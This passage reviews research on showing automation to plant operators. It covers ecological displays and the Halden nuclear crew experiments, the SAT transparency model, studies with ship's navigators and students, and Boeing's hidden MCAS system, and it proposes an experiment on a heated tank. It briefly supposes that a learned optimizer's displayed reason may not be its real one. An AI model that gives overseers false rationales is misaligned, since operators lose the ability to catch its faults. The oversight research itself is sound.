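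The approach has drawbacks. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or evaluated such a controller, though they plan to in a project on electricity, railway and air traffic networks. Someone has to direct the primitives, which may be too much work for a person with other equipment to run. Primitives that come from existing tasks cover only work that analysts have observed or operators can describe. No operator of the tank would have listed "let the cold water push the hot water out of the top" as a subtask, so a controller made of such parts would probably never find that strategy or the €2.90 it saves. The operator would also not have to deal with the unexplained heat flow that comes with it.

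## Evidence from operators

A label that marks a goal as declared, predicted or inferred is useful only if operators read it correctly while running a plant. Furukawa tested displayed intent on a simulated process, and Liu, Nakata and Furuta ran a simple experiment with a turbine controller. Control-room crews are a harder test because they know their own plant well and usually attend to several things at once. The most relevant experiments with such crews come from the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme with simulators that reproduce whole nuclear plants.

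### Ecological displays in a nuclear simulator

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested whether ecological displays help operators in a plant of realistic size. Catherine Burns, one of the team, had earlier tried such displays on a simulated fossil fuel power plant, but her participants were university students, and her results concerned how to combine and navigate displays, not whether ecological displays beat conventional ones. The 2008 study used a simulator of a 1,200 MW boiling water reactor and six licensed crews from an identical plant, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine operator's side of the plant, so the results concern only the turbine operators.

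The crews used three sets of displays. The "traditional" set was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The "advanced" set kept the same diagrams and added some graphics and small trend graphs that process experts had chosen. The third set was ecological. Each crew worked through six scenarios, using each set of displays for one scenario that plant procedures could resolve and one that they could not. Each scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before the first alarm, and then the crew spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem.

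Process experts wrote an ideal solution to each scenario beforehand. During the run, one expert watched the crew and awarded points for each part of the solution they carried out. Lau and colleagues then statistically adjusted the scores for the operators' self-rated workload.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage in the detection phase of the scenarios that no procedure covered, and the differences between displays were negligible elsewhere. The statistical interaction was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in the scores. Ecological displays are meant to help operators notice unforeseen events, so an advantage in detection is plausible. But the crews did no better at dealing with those events after the alarm, although the theory predicted an improvement there too.

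The finding rests on only six periods of at most ten minutes each, because each crew used the ecological displays in just one scenario without a procedure. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which displays were on the screens. The advanced and ecological displays both reduced workload, so the scores, which were adjusted for workload, leave out any benefit that came from making the work easier. On the other hand, the operators used panels like the traditional displays every day and had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, so an advantage over the traditional displays deserves some weight.

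The three sets of displays differed in how they showed the process, but the experiment did not vary what they showed about automatic control. The results therefore support using the mass and energy boxes for the heated tank, but not anything a designer adds to them to represent the optimizer.

### Showing automation to licensed crews

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson report three experiments on displays of automation, all with licensed crews. Two dealt with automation that works locally, on individual plant components. This automation included five types of device, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) define for another Halden simulator in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

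| Device | What it does | On the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action in a safety-critical situation | Stops the heater from starting in an empty tank |
| Controller | Regulates a component | Thermostat |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating limits | 45 °C maximum for the optimizer |
| Protection | Keeps a value within its safety limits | 60 °C cut-out |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | Fills the tank, then starts the heater |

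Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that making these devices observable appears to improve human performance. An older Halden paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002), probably describes the same two experiments. Operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them explicit graphical and verbal feedback about what the automation was doing, while with the other they had to infer it. Only the second experiment found a clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the first identified specific changes that the interface needed.

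If these are the same experiments, the benefit depended on the details of the display, so two designers could both follow the advice to "show the automation" and get different results.

The remaining experiment, which seems to be one that Halden ran in 2009, used a different kind of automation, a software agent that carried out the procedures for starting the reactor, from a cold plant to 50% power. The agent also did some basic monitoring and had its own displays, and the crew had to help when equipment failed. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefits they had found for local devices, and they advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

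Slides by Jamieson appear to describe the same displays. Johnsen (2011) reproduced the slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, the proceedings of a Norwegian human factors forum. An overview divided the start-up into sectors, one for each part of the procedure. Circles showed the status of the agent's activities and what it planned to do next, and a panel gave the details of the current step. When the agent met a problem, such as one with the steam that seals the turbine, it paused and held the plant as it was. The operator dealt with the problem, then pressed "Continue".

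According to the slides, overall task performance was no different with the plant automation than without it, and the operators became worse at detecting problems. They still liked the displays, which increased their trust in the automation. They said the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, but they found the agent's strategy unclear while it was paused and wanted more control over it.

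The slides do not make clear whether "without" means that crews had no agent, or that they had the agent but not its displays. If it means no agent, the poorer detection could be a result of handing over the work and would be weak evidence about the displays.

### Possible reasons for the missing benefit

Overload is one explanation for the poorer detection. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, cite the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that information about automation can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. This is plausible because an operator who is studying the agent's plan is not looking at the process.

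Too much trust could explain this result just as well as overload. The displays increased trust, and operators who trust an agent may check the plant less often. The designer should remove information if the problem is overload, but might add some if the problem is too much trust, for example a list of the faults that the agent does not look for. Workload ratings and a record of where the operators were looking would help to distinguish the two explanations.

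The crews may also have needed little help. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for signs that operators had lost track of the plant while the automation was running it. They had experts examine 17 probable cases, but concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent. If the crews were already following the start-up well enough, a more informative display could have improved little. Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an experiment with automated procedures at the French utility EDF, with a similar result. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, workload or situation awareness (the operators' grasp of what was going on).

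The design of the 2009 experiment makes all these explanations hard to test. Besides the transparency of the automation, the researchers varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. The crews had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. A small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed among so many influences.

This experiment is also hard to compare with the two on local devices because both the type of automation and the way it was displayed were different. The local devices regulate or protect single components, whereas the agent runs a procedure and had dedicated displays. It is therefore unclear from the three experiments whether transparency fails to help with agents or whether a separate display is a poor way to provide it.

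That distinction matters for the heated tank because its optimizer acts on one heater, like a controller, but plans ahead, like the start-up agent. An operator who goes to a separate screen to read its price forecast could miss a slow leak. A designer can reduce that risk by drawing the optimizer's target on the temperature scale and its planned heat on the energy box, where the operator has to look anyway. This seems a sensible precaution, though the Halden experiments did not test it.

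### A scheme that starts from the agent

The main alternative to a display built on the plant's structure is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for soldiers who work with software agents and robots. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes the model as having three levels, each adding to the ones before it. Level 1 covers the agent's goals and intent, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 the outcomes it projects.

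For the tank, a Level 1 display would show that the optimizer is heating the water to 45 °C to lower the bill. Level 2 would add that the price is about to rise from €0.10 to €0.30 per kWh and that the tank can store another 5.8 kWh. Level 3 would add the optimizer's predictions that the tank will reach 45 °C in about 17 minutes and that this will save €1.16.

SAT's three levels explain why the heater is at its current power, which the abstraction hierarchy does not. But all three levels describe the agent, so the explanation would still look coherent if the optimizer's clock were wrong. A designer could combine the two approaches by using SAT's levels as a checklist of what to show about the optimizer and placing each item beside an independent reading that could show it to be wrong.

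In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind the model and concluded that it was too early to accept it as a validated framework. The first of their two kinds of objection was that the displays did not follow the model consistently. Designers put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display, so "Level 2" in one experiment might cover different content from "Level 2" in another. Bhaskara and colleagues had noticed this independently.

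The other objection concerned the results:

- Task performance sometimes improved from level to level as the model predicts, and sometimes did not.
- Workload effects were mostly weak, or appeared on only some of the scales.
- The evidence on trust was at times compelling, but in one experiment it held only for particular blocks of data.
- Few experiments reported situation awareness, the quality in the model's name. One found several of the predicted effects, which Skraaning and colleagues call small, and another found none.

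(They give the size of those small effects as η² = 0.6 to 0.7. Values that high would mean that transparency accounted for most of the variance, so they probably meant 0.06 to 0.07.)

They also wanted a control condition without the model's information, because comparing one level with another does not show whether any of them helps. These are fair criticisms of the experiments, but they do not show that operators have no use for an agent's goals, reasons and predictions. The NRC's reviewers ask for much the same content without relying on the model.

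### Navigators and students

A later experiment with professionals gave more encouraging results. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret an autonomous system that avoids collisions and grounding. They created sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

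The navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays and did not report a higher mental workload. Transparency also made up for the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. But when the display included the reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it was going to do. The researchers therefore advise care where time is short. The delay would hardly matter on the heated tank, which warms slowly.

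The experiment does not contradict the one at Halden, because the tasks were so different. The navigators only had to understand the automation. The nuclear crews also had a plant to look after, and the task they did worse at was detecting problems. Because the navigators had nothing else to do, their experiment could not show what they would have missed while doing other work.

Most of the recent results come from simpler tasks. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. A software adviser recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the students saw only how the adviser had weighted the vehicles' capabilities. In the other half, they also saw how it had made its calculations, which conditions it had taken into account and how those were predicted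 to affect each vehicle. With the fuller information, the students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. This agrees with reviews from 2020, 2022 and 2023, which associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload.

In some earlier experiments of this type, people with more transparent displays became more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The overall score can improve even when operators accept more wrong advice. Suppose an adviser is right in 75 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts 60 of the correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones makes 75 good decisions. If a more transparent display led the same operator to accept 70 of the correct recommendations and reject only 12 of the wrong ones, the total would rise to 82, but the operator would also accept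 three more wrong recommendations. That is an improvement if all mistakes are equally serious. In a plant, one wrong action can be far worse than several missed savings, so an experiment on the tank's display should report separately how often operators stop an optimizer that is wrong.

Showing how confident the automation is might help prevent overreliance, but it made no difference to the students' overall performance. Half of them saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They relied on it less when its confidence was lower, and so rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

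Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates, in a simplified task of avoiding collisions between ships. People followed the decision aid's recommendations more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it took into account. For the tank, this suggests that operators should learn in training which measurements and forecasts the optimizer receives.

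*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that letting people choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate than a fixed level did. The NRC's preference for brief explanations with more detail on request may still save screen space, but it should not be expected to improve decisions by itself.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when a recommendation accompanied it. This complicates the case for ecological design, which gives operators information and lets them choose the action. One possible reason is that a recommendation gives people something definite to check. If so, the tank's planned preheating may serve the same purpose, since the operator can compare it with the price and the energy balance. But ecological displays are meant for events that the optimizer was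 not built for, and in those events there may be no plan to check.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, note that only four of the 18 studies in a well-known 2014 analysis of automation used participants other than students. One of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. A student who has used an adviser for an hour has no habits to unlearn and no expertise for checking its advice, so the benefits could be larger or smaller for a licensed operator.

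### Automation that never needs the operator

Some designers would leave certain automation off the display altogether. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, because people act on the task as though the technology were not there. They contrast it with "seeing-into" transparency, which displays provide by showing the automation.

The case for hiding automation is strongest where it works reliably, acts faster than a person could and requires nothing from the person. The usual example is electronic stability control in cars, which compensates silently when a car loses traction in braking or steering and saves thousands of lives a year. A diagram of what it is doing would not help a driver in a skid. In a control room, a display of every automatic device would also take up attention that the crew needs for the plant. Skraaning and colleagues see this overload in the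 2009 experiment.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers wrongly assume that automation will never need the operator. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, without informing the pilots.

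On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor activated MCAS when nothing was wrong with the angle of attack. The pilots had to counteract a system they could not see, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. (Skraaning and colleagues misprint this as 364.) The flight crew manual did not mention MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the training for pilots switching to the new model.

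Boeing had reasons to hide MCAS besides sparing pilots unnecessary information. Skraaning and colleagues quote minutes of a Boeing meeting, according to which "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if the company presented MCAS as a new function. Boeing also considered a warning light for MCAS failure, but merged it with another system's indicator. A manufacturer may therefore have commercial reasons to prefer hidden automation, and a regulator should ask for evidence that the operator will not need to see it.

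Skraaning and colleagues do not think the accidents refute the case for hiding automation. They suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree, if maintenance had been less prone to failure and if the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. That may be so, but the designers would have had to get all of this right in advance. Ecological design starts from the observation that designers cannot foresee every failure, so they cannot be sure that an automated system will never need the operator.

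A better test of whether automation belongs on the display is what it can do when it goes wrong. If stability control only stops working, the driver still has an ordinary car. MCAS could push the nose down because of a false reading, so the pilots needed to know that it existed and how to stop it. By this test, the tank's optimizer belongs on the display, since a fault in it can heat the water at the wrong time. The mixing valve could stay in the background in normal operation, but operators should still be able to call up its flow readings, because these can expose a drifting thermometer even when every other reading on the screen matches it.

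A learned controller does not fit easily into either approach. Skraaning and colleagues expect AI to enter nuclear plants in forms that even its developers do not fully understand, which rules out showing operators exactly how it works. Hiding the AI from operators would repeat the mistake made with MCAS. They propose instead giving operators a simplified rationale that lets them judge the system's decisions. As of 2020, they had not identified any explicit design method for this.

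### The comparison that is missing

None of the experiments described here gave licensed operators an ecological display of a learned optimizer running a plant. Each tested part of that combination. Lau and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators, but did not vary how the displays showed automation. The crews in the 2009 experiment had a visible agent, but it followed human-written procedures. The adviser in the student experiment applied weightings and conditions that the experimenters had chosen.

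Jamieson helped design the MPC Elucidator, a display for optimizers, in response to predictive-control screens that spread tables of numbers over several pages. The Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) describes a project to extend ecological design to optimizers and predictive controllers, on the grounds that people both misuse and underuse complex automation.

With a learned optimizer, unlike a predictive controller, the displayed reason may not be the real one, and an experiment would have to include this possibility. On the heated tank, it could compare three displays:

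| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Plant only | Mass and energy boxes, temperature, heater power |
| Separate panel | The same, with the optimizer's target, reasons and predictions on another screen |
| Combined | The same information about the optimizer, drawn on the boxes and the temperature scale |

A difference between the plant-only display and the other two would show the value of the information. A difference between the separate and combined displays would show that its position matters, which neither Furukawa's comparison nor the Halden experiments could establish.

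The scenarios should include normal preheating, so that operators who always intervene do not get a good score. In another scenario, the supplier has changed the tariff, but the optimizer still heats the tank at 16:40 and the display still lists cost savings as the reason. A stuck heater would test whether operators can tell a fault in the plant from a decision by the optimizer. A slow leak, unrelated to the optimizer, would show whether the extra information distracts them, as it may have distracted the crews in 2009.

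Such an experiment would need more crews than Lau and colleagues had. The simplest analysis would count how many crews do better with the combined display and how many with the separate one. With six crews, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if all six do better with the same display (p = 0.03). If one of them does better with the other display, p rises to 0.22. With twelve crews, ten doing better with the same display would be enough (p = 0.04). Licensed crews are hard to obtain in such numbers, so researchers might first test the designs on students to eliminate the weaker ones, then use the crews to compare the best two.
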